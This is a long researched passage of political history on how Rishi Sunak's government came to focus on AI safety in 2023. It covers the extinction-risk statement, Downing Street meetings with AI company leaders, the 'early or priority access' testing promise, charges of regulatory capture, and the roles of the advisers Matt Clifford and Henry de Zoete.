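More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of publication. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gave most prominence to Hinton and Bengio, whom it described as the two most cited computer scientists, and to the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Other signatories included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI; Ilya Sutskever, one of the scientists behind the GPT models; and a former president of Estonia. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists researchers based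 in Britain, including David Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge, and Victoria Krakovna and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a member of the House of Lords, signed too. LeCun did not sign, nor did any of the leaders of Meta, where he worked.

The list of signatories was stronger than that of the March pause letter. The center confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, which avoided the fake names that had embarrassed the letter's organisers. The chief executives of the leading AI companies also signed, whereas few people at those companies had signed the letter. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had voiced such worries only in private. A government that wanted good relations with AI companies could ignore a demand that they stop their work for six months, but it was much harder to ignore the companies'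 own leaders when they agreed that their work might be catastrophic. Their support was also easier to welcome because they were not asking for anything in particular.

### Who could have seen it before publication

The statement on extinction risk was published on 30 May, after Sunak's remarks about guardrails and the UK government's mention of "existential threats". It could therefore have started the shift only if Downing Street knew about it in advance.

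That is possible, because the center had been collecting signatures before it published the statement. Roose reported that it first showed the text to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and that the text then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed. He did not say when this began. Reaching more than 350 people and checking their identities must have taken some time, so many of them probably knew about the statement by mid-May. Hinton may already have seen it when he met Burghart. Hughes noted that another signatory, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, was advising the government on AI.

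TIME's two sources for the meeting on 24 May said that Sunak asked the chief executives why they had signed the statement, which would mean he knew of it by then. They may be right, or they may have connected a more general conversation about risk with a declaration that soon became famous. If they are right, the statement could have contributed to the wording of 24 May. To explain the guardrails remarks as well, it would have had to reach Sunak nearly a week earlier, and nobody has claimed that it did.

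### Sunak's reply

Sunak responded on the day of publication. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* records that he retweeted the statement and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." In remarks to broadcasters, he briefly offered reassurance, then said Britain could play a "leadership role" by working "not just with the companies, but with countries around the world". He had raised AI at the G7 and would do so again in Washington the following week.

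Sunak referred to the statement repeatedly. On 7 June, in a Sky News interview that The Independent reported, he said that "the creators themselves" had talked about risks on the scale of nuclear war and pandemics, and at London Tech Week he called them the field's pioneers. In his October speech he read out the statement in full and attributed it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts", although he described losing control of AI as the most unlikely of the dangers he listed.

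The statement on extinction risk influenced Sunak's language more clearly than any other document from that spring. Since it proposed no policy, he could borrow only its language, which he used mostly to invoke the signatories' authority. They included philosophers, climate scientists and experts on pandemics, but in June Sunak spoke of the creators and pioneers of AI, because their warnings were the hardest to dismiss. A prime minister who raises human extinction on his own account risks sounding foolish, but after 30 May Sunak could raise it by quoting other people. He announced the summit a week later.

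The American government was changing its tone as well. The center pointed out in its newsletter that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction risk a few months earlier, and that the Biden administration's new research plan called for work on the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence. The center had an interest in presenting both governments as converts, but the similar shift in Washington is some evidence against explanations that depend on particular people in London. It fits better with causes common to both governments, such as the release of GPT-4, Hinton's resignation, and the three chief executives, who met Biden and Kamala Harris in the same month that they met Sunak.

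### Whether the public was alarmed

Hinton's resignation and the statement might also have influenced Sunak by worrying voters. Verdict wrote in June that lawmakers were "under increasing pressure" to legislate on AI, but gave no figures for how many people were worried. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety presented "a recent poll", in which 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future, as evidence of "growing public sentiment".

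The figure is of little use for explaining Sunak's change of view. The center did not name the pollster or give the sample size, dates or question wording. The respondents were American, and a single result cannot show that concern is growing. People may also agree with an alarming sentence in a survey without caring enough to change their vote. Good evidence of public pressure on Sunak would come from asking British adults the same question before 1 May and again after 30 May. A count of newspaper stories over the same weeks would show whether opinion followed the coverage.

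Sunak's words suggest that he was expecting public alarm more than responding to it. On 30 May he said "People will be concerned by the reports", and on 7 June he said that when people heard the comparison with nuclear war "they'll rightly be worried". He did not claim that voters were already raising the subject with him. Not all of his ministers sounded as if they were facing a frightened public, either. On 6 June Paul Scully, the minister for technology and the digital economy, told a conference not to concentrate only on a "Terminator-style scenario", although he accepted that badly managed AI could lead to "dystopia".

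A prime minister has to respond to dramatic headlines whatever the polls show, and that is probably enough to explain the reassurance Sunak offered on 30 May. It explains the summit less well, because he could have tried to calm people by saying only that he was looking at the matter very carefully.

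## The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street

On the evening of 24 May 2023, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, in Downing Street. All three signed the extinction statement that came out six days later. Nobody can show that Sunak read any of Hogarth's essay, but he certainly heard from these three men. It is much harder to establish what they told him and how much of it he already believed.

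### The companies in Sunak's diary

British ministers publish lists of the organisations they meet, with a few words on the purpose. The UK Government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, January to March 2023* (2023) and *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2023* (2023) cover the months before and during the shift. They list five meetings with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or Google's parent, Alphabet.

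| Date in 2023 | Company | Purpose, as officials recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February | OpenAI | Uses of AI in public services, and a demonstration of a multimodal model |
| 24 April | DeepMind | Opportunities and risks of frontier AI, and Britain's role in developing it |
| 24 May | DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI | Risks and opportunities of frontier AI |
| 26 May | Alphabet, Google UK and Ireland | Britain's strengths in technology, the white paper and guardrails, and Google's investments |
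| 12 June | Google DeepMind, with about 30 other guests | Dinner at No 10 for London Tech Week |

Dunn reports that Altman played Sunak a faked recording of a voice. This was probably at the February meeting, because OpenAI appears only once in that quarter's list and a multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text. In June 2023 Business Insider relayed a report that Altman had done something similar for somebody else, using an unreleased OpenAI model to make Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, appear to deliver a speech by John F. Kennedy.

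Dunn thinks Sunak grasped how "weird and frightening" people found this technology. But a good fake of somebody's voice is a reason to worry about fraud and disinformation much more than about extinction. Officials recorded no discussion of risk that day, and the purpose they gave sounds more like a sales visit than a warning. Six weeks later the government published a white paper that called specific action on large language models premature.

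The meeting with DeepMind on 24 April is the first in either list for which officials mentioned the risks of AI, and it took place more than three weeks before Sunak's remarks about guardrails. Earlier that month Sunak had also met two American venture capital firms, discussing AI's future in Britain with Greylock Partners and investment with Andreessen Horowitz. Officials did not mention risks for either meeting.

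Officials listed only the company's name, but the visitor was presumably Hassabis. Dunn writes that Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, but he gives no date and mentions the briefing only in passing, in an account of how Hassabis later persuaded Keir Starmer's cabinet of AI's benefits. If the briefing took place on 24 April, a leading AI developer discussed existential risk with Sunak in person before the shift began. There is no evidence that Hogarth or Hinton did the same.

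Dunn may have meant the meeting in May, or a conversation missing from the official lists. He does not report Hassabis's answer. Sunak also had other reasons to see Hassabis. Google had just put its AI research under Hassabis's leadership in London, which Sunak boasted about in his June speech. The wording of the meeting's purpose may partly reflect hindsight, since officials last updated that list in October 2023, when the government used the words "frontier" and "risks" routinely. On the day of the meeting, ministers announced the £100 million taskforce mainly as a way to build British capability.

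### Two accounts of 24 May

Chloe Smith, who was running the science department during Michelle Donelan's maternity leave, also attended the meeting. The UK government published a joint statement that evening. In it, officials attributed three general points to Sunak alone: that AI was the defining technology of the time, that its success depended on guardrails, and that Britain was well placed to lead the international discussion of safety. They attributed the discussion of risks, including "existential threats", to everyone present.

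The companies made very few commitments. The two sides discussed "voluntary actions that labs are considering" to manage the risks, along with possible ways for countries to cooperate on safety and regulation. The chief executives promised to work closely with the taskforce, but that promise follows a passage about better public services, which the taskforce was supposed to deliver. Officials added in the next sentence that the taskforce would also "advance approaches to AI safety". In late May, the taskforce was therefore still meant to improve public services, as it had been in April, but the safety purpose it had in June was beginning to appear.

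In *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears*, Blewett (2023) treated the meeting that night as part of a change already under way, writing that Sunak "has been hardening his tone towards AI".

Twenty months later, TIME published a more dramatic version from two people with knowledge of the meeting. They said the visitors posed for photographs in Sunak's private office, then the chief executives and their advisers sat opposite the prime minister and his officials in the cabinet room. After a polite conversation about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised them by saying he wanted to discuss the risks. He asked why they had signed a worrying declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit on AI safety and got each of them to agree that British officials could test new models before release.

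None of the last three details is in the joint statement, and none was public on 24 May. The declaration came out on 30 May. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) confirms that Sunak announced the summit during his trip to the United States in the week before London Tech Week. He announced the access on 12 June. Either Downing Street knew and planned more than it said at the time, or the two sources mixed up later events with what they remembered of the meeting.

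The access agreement is the easiest of the three to believe. Sunak announced it nineteen days later in words his staff had negotiated with the companies, so somebody must have asked for it by early June. A meeting with all three chief executives was the obvious occasion to ask. Officials may have left it out of the joint statement because they had not yet settled the wording.

The invitation is plausible too, since a world summit takes time to plan and No 10 may well have been gauging interest in May. But on 12 June Sunak was still saying only that the event would be held "later this year", so the November date in TIME's account looks like a detail added for readers rather than something he told his guests.

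It is harder to judge whether Sunak asked about the declaration. He could have done so only if somebody had shown or described the text to No 10 in advance. The organisers had been circulating it, and the companies' staff had to deal with Sunak's officials to arrange the visit, so it would have been natural for them to warn No 10. The sources cannot have been thinking of the pause letter of March, because the three men had not signed it and it did not compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war. But they might well have remembered Sunak asking about extinction in general terms, and later linked his question to the declaration, which people came to associate with the subject.

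The visitors' surprise is hard to accept as told. Sunak had talked to reporters about guardrails only days before. DeepMind had already met him about the risks, so Hassabis at least can hardly have been surprised. A week before the meeting, Altman had told the US Senate that the technology must be kept in check, as UKTN's *Rishi Sunak talks AI regulation with Sam Altman and other CEOs* noted. Perhaps they expected a few words on safety and a photograph, and were surprised that the prime minister wanted a proper discussion.

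Sunak probably pressed them on the risks and asked for access, and the account probably grew neater as people retold it. The briefing paper that officials prepared for him would settle most of this, as would a dated email sending No 10 a draft of the declaration.

The claim that Sunak raised the risks himself, even if true, is weaker evidence of his independence than people who cite it suppose. By 24 May, DeepMind had already discussed the subject with him, and Dunn reports that officials had heard a briefing from OpenAI and Anthropic about how poorly the companies understood their own models. Sunak could have opened that day's discussion by repeating to the companies what they had already told his government.

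### Sundar Pichai, two days later

On 26 May Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet and therefore Hassabis's ultimate boss, at the government's offices in Darlington, in north-east England. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023), they discussed growth, the white paper, how to have the right guardrails "whilst driving forward innovation", and international cooperation on "safe and responsible" AI. Officials did not mention existential threats.

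The comparison is useful because the prime minister, the week and the subject were the same. If Sunak had been so alarmed that he talked of little else, the danger should have come up again. Officials sometimes leave things out of such summaries, and Google's investments in Britain gave them a reason to keep this one positive. Still, the graver language appeared only when Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were in the room together. That fits the idea that they raised the subject, though Sunak may just have thought they were the right people to ask about it.

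### "Early or priority access"

At London Tech Week Sunak said that the three companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". This was the most concrete thing Britain got from them, but the wording was vague. "Early" access suggests access before the public has it, while "priority" access could mean only that British researchers would be served first after a model's release. The "or" allowed a company to choose whichever was easier. Sunak did not say which models he meant, how long the testers would have, or what would happen if they found something dangerous.

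Reporters could not establish exactly what the companies had agreed to. Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, understood that some of the companies' work on risk would pass to British universities, whereas the two sources in TIME's account recalled a deal for government testers. His publication asked all three companies how the access would work. Only Anthropic replied, saying only that it supported Sunak's work on safety and looked forward to collaborating. According to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023), it was still unclear a week after the speech what the companies had pledged to share.

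TIME reported that a small team inside Downing Street was also trying to work out what the prime minister had just announced. One question was whether Britain would receive the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Britain would need them to run a model on its own computers and study its inner workings, rather than only send it questions and read the answers. Another question was where the tests would take place, because if the models stayed on the companies' computers, employees could watch the government's tests and perhaps adjust a model to pass them.

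The government asked for the weights, and the companies refused. They feared that other governments, including undemocratic ones, would demand the same, and they had spent millions protecting the weights from theft. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could do the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface, and they admitted in private that asking had been a mistake. They also concluded that keeping the companies friendly was more important than confronting them and risking the loss of access.

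The compromise on spying was more balanced. The companies agreed not to log the government's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they would ask it about a harmless virus, reasoning that a model able to design advanced experiments with that virus could also design them with a dangerous one.

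The companies' record since then has been uneven. At the Bletchley summit Sunak announced a broader agreement to test new models before release. By spring 2024, according to a Politico investigation that the AI Safety Newsletter summarised, only Google DeepMind had let the British institute run such tests. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models without one, and Jack Clark, one of its founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". OpenAI later disclosed that the institute had tested o1 before release, and Anthropic disclosed the same about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release.

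Then DeepMind, which had been the most cooperative, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without giving the institute prior access, as TIME established in *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. The company said it had shared the model with the institute, but did not say it had done so before the release. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter about the missing safety information. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, reported that they accused the company of breaking commitments it had made at a 2024 summit, which were separate from the promise to Sunak.

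Parliament cannot easily check whether companies are giving this access now. In January 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan was asked in a written question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models. He replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on its testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The promise of June 2023 did lead to tests, but each company has largely been free to decide when to keep it, and outsiders mostly learn of a test when the company chooses to mention it.

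### The charge of regulatory capture

Suspicion that the companies were steering British policy arose almost at once. The Next Web warned in June 2023 that, without a legal framework, the companies could influence how the government approached the safety of their own products. After the summit, von Thun, who works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, co-wrote a Guardian article called *Rishi Sunak’s AI plan has no teeth*. He complained that Sunak had put big technology companies ahead of civil society, and "far-fetched existential risks" ahead of everyday harms.

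Talk of catastrophe could help a rich AI company if governments respond with licences and compulsory tests that start-ups can't afford. It could also leave ministers less time for the harms of products already on sale, such as biased decisions, the use of artists' work without payment, or the growing power of a few firms.

The licensing version of the theory predicts that the three companies would gain protection from competitors, which does not fit what happened. Sunak created no licence and no compulsory test that would have held back their rivals. Altman was publicly asking for regulation that month, and the British government gave him much less than he asked for. He may have found it easy to ask for rules he didn't expect to get, but the companies would still have gone without the predicted protection.

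The complaint about attention is stronger. The summit did concentrate on extreme risks, and the chief executives got a private meeting that campaigners against algorithmic bias did not. But Sunak also gave time to present-day concerns. On 4 May he discussed AI's effects on the music business with Universal Music Group. The white paper, which listed many ordinary harms, also remained the government's policy.

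The critics' strongest argument is that the taskforce depended on the companies. It could do its job only if they opened their models to it, and they could stop doing so whenever they liked. The retreat over the weights shows the effect of this dependence. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the institute that grew out of the taskforce, told TIME, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs", and added that this was hard to avoid in a voluntary system. Dunn argues more broadly that a country without its own leading models could only host discussions about other people's.

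Ministers had already chosen a voluntary system in the white paper on 29 March, when they were hardly talking about existential risk, so the companies did not need a meeting in May to obtain one. That choice made the government dependent on the companies' goodwill. If industry lobbying led to the choice, it happened before the white paper and probably concerned growth and red tape.

The AI companies also disagreed with one another. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister who was then Meta's chief lobbyist, protested about the government's focus on safety: "You're putting people off AI." Meta lost that argument, although it was far larger than OpenAI or Anthropic. Nobody has produced a document or a witness to show that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were trying to capture the policy at Meta's expense, though Meta did have more to fear from rules about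 dangerous models because it gave its own away for anyone to use.

Supporters of the companies answer that the executives' fears were sincere. Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes the line and criticises his more recent appeal to "de-escalate the rhetoric". OpenAI did not yet exist when he wrote the warning, and he had no other AI company to promote, so it is hard to see it as marketing. His sincerity is only a partial defence, though, because people who honestly believe a technology is dangerous may also believe their own company is the safest one to build it, and may ask with a clear conscience for policies that suit them.

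There is decent evidence that the companies' ideas got into policy. The Independent reported that Sunak said in October 2023 that developers "don't always fully understand what their models could become capable of". According to Dunn, OpenAI and Anthropic executives had given a similar warning to the White House and then to British officials. The June access promise was meant to help researchers "build better evaluations", which are tests of what a model can do. Morrison noted that DeepMind had recently proposed a framework for measuring severe risks in future systems. Researchers outside the companies also wanted evaluations, so the promise can't be credited to DeepMind alone.

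Sunak drew on the companies' warning to argue that if developers did not understand their models, governments had to check them. A company trying to capture its regulator would not obviously want such checks, but it could easily accept them while they were voluntary and the results mostly secret.

### Sunak's post at Anthropic

In October 2025, fifteen months after Sunak left office, the public learned that he had become a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. He took a similar post at the same time at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. The appointments looked like confirmation to people who already suspected industry capture.

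Former ministers have to ask the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments for advice before they take such jobs. Its letter to Sunak, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), dated September and published in October, records that he had met Anthropic once, at the round table of 24 May 2023, and had held no one-to-one meetings with it. He might also have come across its staff at large events such as the Bletchley summit. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for what he did in office.

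The committee was more concerned about the future. It noted that some of Sunak's policies might look helpful to Anthropic, and that the company had a large interest in British rules on AI. It told him that until July 2026, two years after his last day as prime minister, he should not lobby the government for Anthropic, advise the company on British government contracts, or start any contact with officials on its behalf. His work for the company was to be limited to strategy, economics and geopolitics. Sunak said that Anthropic had approached him after he stopped leading his party, and that he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had founded.

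The committee relied on what Sunak, Anthropic and the Cabinet Office told it. The Cabinet Office stated that agreements between Anthropic and the government "took place after you left office", referring to a memorandum and a research partnership of 2025. Neither the Cabinet Office nor the committee discussed the access promise of June 2023, which Sunak himself had announced, naming Anthropic. The promise covered three companies and required something of Anthropic, so it was hardly a favour. But the letter should have mentioned it, because it was a direct arrangement between his government and his future employer.

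The 2025 appointment is weak evidence about Sunak's policy in 2023. The job could have influenced him only if he had hoped for it at the time, and there is no sign that he did. The appointment shows that he and the company ended up on good terms, but their cooperation over testing would be enough to explain that.

His opinions since then have suited the industry. At a conference in November 2025, he told Olson that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate," and he praised OpenAI and others for working well with the researchers in London who test their models (Olson 2025, *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*). Olson thought his view had "softened considerably" since the summit. His tone certainly had, but he was already arguing against a rush to regulate in October 2023, and he never introduced an AI bill as prime minister.

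## Matt Clifford, Henry de Zoete and the advisers around the prime minister

Sunak dealt with the three AI companies through a handful of advisers who already knew the people running them. Matt Clifford designed the taskforce that the companies promised to help, and Henry de Zoete, according to Dunn, arranged for officials to hear the companies' warnings. Both men worked close enough to the prime minister for their views to reach him. It is harder to say when they began urging him to take the danger seriously, and how far he had already made up his mind by then.

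### What the government asked Clifford to do

In 2011 Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which brings together people who want to start technology businesses and gives them their first funding. From 2022 he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative science and is loosely modelled on the American military research agency DARPA. He had trained as a statistician and was not an AI researcher, but for four years he had written a weekly newsletter that regularly covered AI and geopolitics. A profile in TIME, written after Labour took office in 2024, described him as on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI firms.

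Early in 2023 the government asked Clifford for advice on foundation models. He described the job to Warnock (2023) in *UK government should have intervened in DeepMind, says EF's Matt Clifford*, an interview the start-up publication Sifted ran on 24 March, five days before the white paper. The government wanted to know whether the British state should own any AI capabilities, or the infrastructure behind them, instead of paying for access. For example, it might commission a large language model for public services from British-controlled companies, or buy computing power to train one.

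Clifford thought it would be "a very unusual decision" to build a full competitor to OpenAI. The best researchers earned low to middle seven figures, and he could imagine critical headlines if the government paid that much. He still wanted Britain to build something. He borrowed an argument from Hogarth's 2018 essay, that countries would become either makers or takers of AI, and that one that only regulated other people's models would end up with other people's values. He also regretted that ministers had not kept DeepMind independent in 2014.

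When Clifford discussed safety in the interview, he said that alignment research was "undersupplied by the market", so it might be an interesting area for government money. He also said that the state could be a good first customer for "extremely robust, extremely aligned language models". People can accept these arguments without believing in a catastrophe, since a hospital has every reason to want software that does what its staff intend, and economists commonly recommend public money for research that companies neglect.

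He may have been more worried than he let on, since he was talking to a business audience about an economic brief. Even so, the person designing the taskforce recommended work on alignment three weeks before Hogarth's Financial Times essay and more than five weeks before Hinton left Google, so neither event can have given him the idea.

### How the taskforce turned to safety

The government announced the taskforce's £100 million on 24 April. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* said that Clifford would advise the prime minister and the science secretary on the taskforce's development until they found a chair. The money would go into building infrastructure for foundation models and buying the models for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. In *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023),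 a note to clients from the same day as the announcement, the law firm Akin Gump took this to mean that Britain would develop models to rival ChatGPT.

The April announcement also contained more about safety than its headline purpose suggests. Officials wrote that the taskforce would act as "a global standard bearer for AI safety". Donelan went further, saying that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of these systems, and adding, "that is exactly what this taskforce will prioritise". She reasoned that people and businesses would not adopt AI they did not trust. Safety here mostly meant dependable products, much as it had in Clifford's interview a month earlier.

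The taskforce's turn towards safety seems to have begun before Hogarth arrived in June, so his arrival, which Politico has credited with the change, is hard to accept as the whole explanation. In its statement of 24 May, the UK government expected the taskforce to "advance approaches to AI safety which will inform international approaches". This went beyond what Donelan had said in April, because a unit that bought reliable software for British hospitals would have had little to teach other governments. Sunak then presented the whole £100 million as funding for safety research on 12 June, six days before he named Hogarth as chair.

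Hogarth might have been advising informally before his appointment. Emran Mian, a senior official in the science department, told MPs on 8 November that Hogarth had come in "about six months ago", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Mian was probably rounding up from a little under five months. But if he was being exact, Hogarth arrived in early May, before the statement, and could have influenced its wording.

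Clifford is more likely than de Zoete to have initiated the change. He writes on his website that he led the design work for the taskforce, and the April announcement supports this. He already favoured public spending on alignment, and he was an adviser during the weeks when the taskforce's purpose changed, but none of this records him proposing the change. De Zoete's official biography credits him with leading Britain's AI strategy, including setting up the AI Security Institute, the taskforce's successor. Both claims could be true, since Clifford could have designed the unit while de Zoete ran the policy from No 10, but neither establishes who decided that the unit should study dangerous models.

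Later descriptions of the taskforce are poor guides to its original purpose, because people looking back tend to give it whichever purpose its successor has at the time. According to the TIME profile, Clifford helped design a "Frontier AI Task Force" in spring 2023 "to lead AI safety research". But it did not get that name until September, and the purpose announced in April was much wider. The emphasis moved again in February 2025, when the government made what Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*, called a significant change to its approach to AI safety.

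Cost is a simpler possible explanation for the change. Clifford told the same Commons committee that GPT-4 was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected 2024's models to have had 10 to 100 times that investment. That would be $600 million to $6 billion for one model, or roughly five to fifty times the taskforce's initial budget. Britain could not have competed with the leading companies on £100 million, but it could afford to hire people to test their models, and very few other governments were trying to do so. An official who cared only about British prestige might have reached the same conclusion without worrying about extinction.

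This is an inference, and no minister or adviser appears to have given cost as the reason. Cost explains why ministers would drop any hope of rivalling OpenAI, but not why they chose safety when the taskforce could have spent the money on modest tools for schools and hospitals, as it originally planned.

The UK government announced that Hogarth's taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research" while also "seizing the extraordinary opportunities" of foundation models, which left most of its work for him to define. Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic's Jack Clark published a post titled *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023). Mian credited Hogarth with building an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Clifford became the board's vice-chair, which the UK government said showed coordination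 across its work on advanced AI. The official record suggests that others decided to move towards safety, and that Hogarth then turned their stated interest into a working research team.

Clifford's business ties deserve the same scrutiny as Hogarth's shares. His website lists Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as a backer of Entrepreneur First but gives no date, so it is unclear whether Hassabis had already invested when Clifford was designing a unit that would test DeepMind's models. The investment matters more if he had, because it would have given Clifford a financial connection to one of the companies while he was helping to decide how the government should deal with them. Clifford now leads international affairs at Anthropic, but that job, like Sunak's later post there, is poor evidence of either man's motives in 2023.

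### The TalkTV interview

On Monday 5 June, two days before Sunak announced the summit, Clifford appeared on the British channel TalkTV. The fullest account of what he said is an agency report in The Irish Times, *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons within two years*.

Clifford began by separating near-term risks from long-term ones. He called the near-term risks "actually pretty scary", because people could already use AI to create "new recipes for bio weapons" or to launch large cyber-attacks. The long-term, existential risk in the previous week's statement concerned what might happen if people made an intelligence greater than their own, which he compared to creating a new species. Asked for the chance that AI could wipe out humanity, he said, "I think it is not zero."

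He then went back to weapons, saying that the models he expected in two years' time could pose very dangerous threats "that could kill many humans – not all humans". He wanted global regulation and research into how to control the models, "because right now we don't" know how. He also talked about AI curing diseases and helping the economy become carbon neutral.

Clifford also discussed two years as a timeline for computers to surpass human intelligence, but he conceded that this was at the "bullish end of the spectrum", meaning that only people who expected very fast progress would agree with it. He therefore offered two years as a reasonable period for worrying about weapons but an unusually short one for superintelligence, a distinction that was missing from the headlines.

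The Independent's headline, *AI could 'kill many humans' within two years, warns Sunak adviser*, used Clifford's most alarming words. The National (2023) wrote that AI systems were "on track" to become powerful enough to kill many people within two years. Clifford had been describing the danger of people misusing AI to make weapons or attack computers, but both versions left those people out. The Irish Times kept the weapons in its headline and came closer to what he meant. Verdict understated the danger he saw, wrongly reporting that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at "zero".

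Clifford later said that the headlines about AI killing many humans within two years did not reflect his views, according to the IET, the professional body for British engineers. His complaint was fair, but he had said the words, and journalists were always likely to quote them without his qualifications. He did not retract his warning about weapons.

Clifford's claim that AI could already help people create new biological weapons was a bigger problem than the headlines. He offered no evidence for it in the reported remarks, and he sounded much calmer in November, when he told the Commons committee about the risk of cyber-attacks and biological attacks, "Our view is that today the risk, from today's models, is relatively low." He may have learned from the taskforce's tests over the summer, or he may have spoken too loosely on television. A minister who had heard only his June remarks would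 have thought the danger was closer than Clifford did in November.

The interview came too late to have started the shift, but it shows how much Clifford's public language had changed since March, when he had presented alignment as a worthwhile investment. He may have become more worried in those ten weeks, or the extinction statement may have made it easier for a government adviser to speak openly. The National noted that Sunak was hours from leaving for Washington, which might suggest that Downing Street planned the warning to prepare the public for the summit. If so, the result was awkward, because Sunak spent part of his trip trying to avoid "scaremongering".

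Clifford also compared AI with the early days of Covid-19, when people found it easy to dismiss warnings about something unfamiliar. The analogy suited a government that had modelled its AI unit on the Vaccine Taskforce. It probably influenced Sunak, who had been chancellor when the pandemic arrived, though he has not said that it persuaded him.

### Clifford on Sunak's reasons

In November 2023, two days before his ten weeks as Sunak's representative for the summit ended, Clifford gave the Commons committee the most detailed account of the prime minister's thinking by anybody who had worked for him on AI. He said Sunak had observed in the summer that AI systems already had abilities that surprised their creators, and that much more powerful systems would follow in 2024. More investment made them more capable, but neither governments nor developers could predict what they would be able to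 do, especially in particular fields. Unless somebody intervened, they would be available to almost anyone.

By this argument, a government has reason to test a new product if it might help a terrorist to make a biological weapon and its maker cannot rule this out before building it. Sunak could accept that without believing that an AI system would try to destroy humanity, or even that it was likely to. This helps to explain why he could call for urgent action in public while declining to say whether he believed in existential risk.

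Clifford defined safety broadly. The first question he put to the MPs was what powerful systems could do and who should have access to them. Nothing like it appeared in the published highlights of his March interview. His second question was whether the systems did what their users intended. This is alignment, which in March he had wanted the government to fund. He also accepted that unfair bias was a safety risk, and he rejected the division between long-term and short-term dangers because 12 months was a long time in AI.

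A few months after the summit, Clifford gave Sunak most of the credit in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*. He said much of what happened in 2023 resulted from the prime minister's belief that there was "a limited window of time to act" and that Britain was small and nimble enough to use it. He also challenged the argument of Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's former chief adviser, that politicians have very little power. In Clifford's experience, things did get done when there was "clarity from the top, urgency from the top, and real air cover".

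Clifford had gone back to his company by then and had less need to please Downing Street, though he still chaired a government agency. His testimony is good evidence that Sunak drove the work forward once he had decided on it. It is much weaker evidence about the weeks before, because Clifford does not explain where Sunak's belief in a limited window came from, though he mentioned that having DeepMind in Britain gave politicians access to people like Hassabis. An adviser may also credit a prime minister with the adviser's own reasoning, out of courtesy or because, after months of working together, neither remembers who said it first.

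According to Clifford, Sunak's argument began with the claim that the systems surprised even the people who made them. The companies gave a very similar warning at the briefing de Zoete arranged, so the date of that briefing is important.

### When de Zoete arrived

De Zoete worked with Cummings as a political adviser in the education department from 2010 to 2013, and later joined him on the Vote Leave campaign for Brexit. According to the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*, he co-founded Look After My Bills, a service that moved households to cheaper energy deals, and sold it in 2019. He has since invested his own money in more than a hundred start-ups.

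Dunn writes that de Zoete had worked in Silicon Valley with Sam Altman, but the official biographies suggest a looser connection. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* says the investment firm Y Combinator backed the company he founded in 2014. Altman ran Y Combinator until 2019, so the two men could easily have known each other without being colleagues.

In Dunn's account, de Zoete came to Downing Street in 2022, thrilled by AI but worried about its power. On arrival he told Simon Case, the cabinet secretary and head of the civil service, that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had recently warned the White House, and he then arranged the London briefing. His official biography lists him as the prime minister's AI adviser only from 2023. It also lists him as a non-executive member of the Cabinet Office board from 2020 to 2024, an outside role advising on how the department is run.

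Both dates can be right. Sunak became prime minister on 25 October 2022, which left about ten weeks of that year for de Zoete to start working for him. De Zoete might have helped informally in those weeks and received the title later. Before he held any post in No 10, his seat on the board also gave him a reason to know Case and an easy way to warn him.

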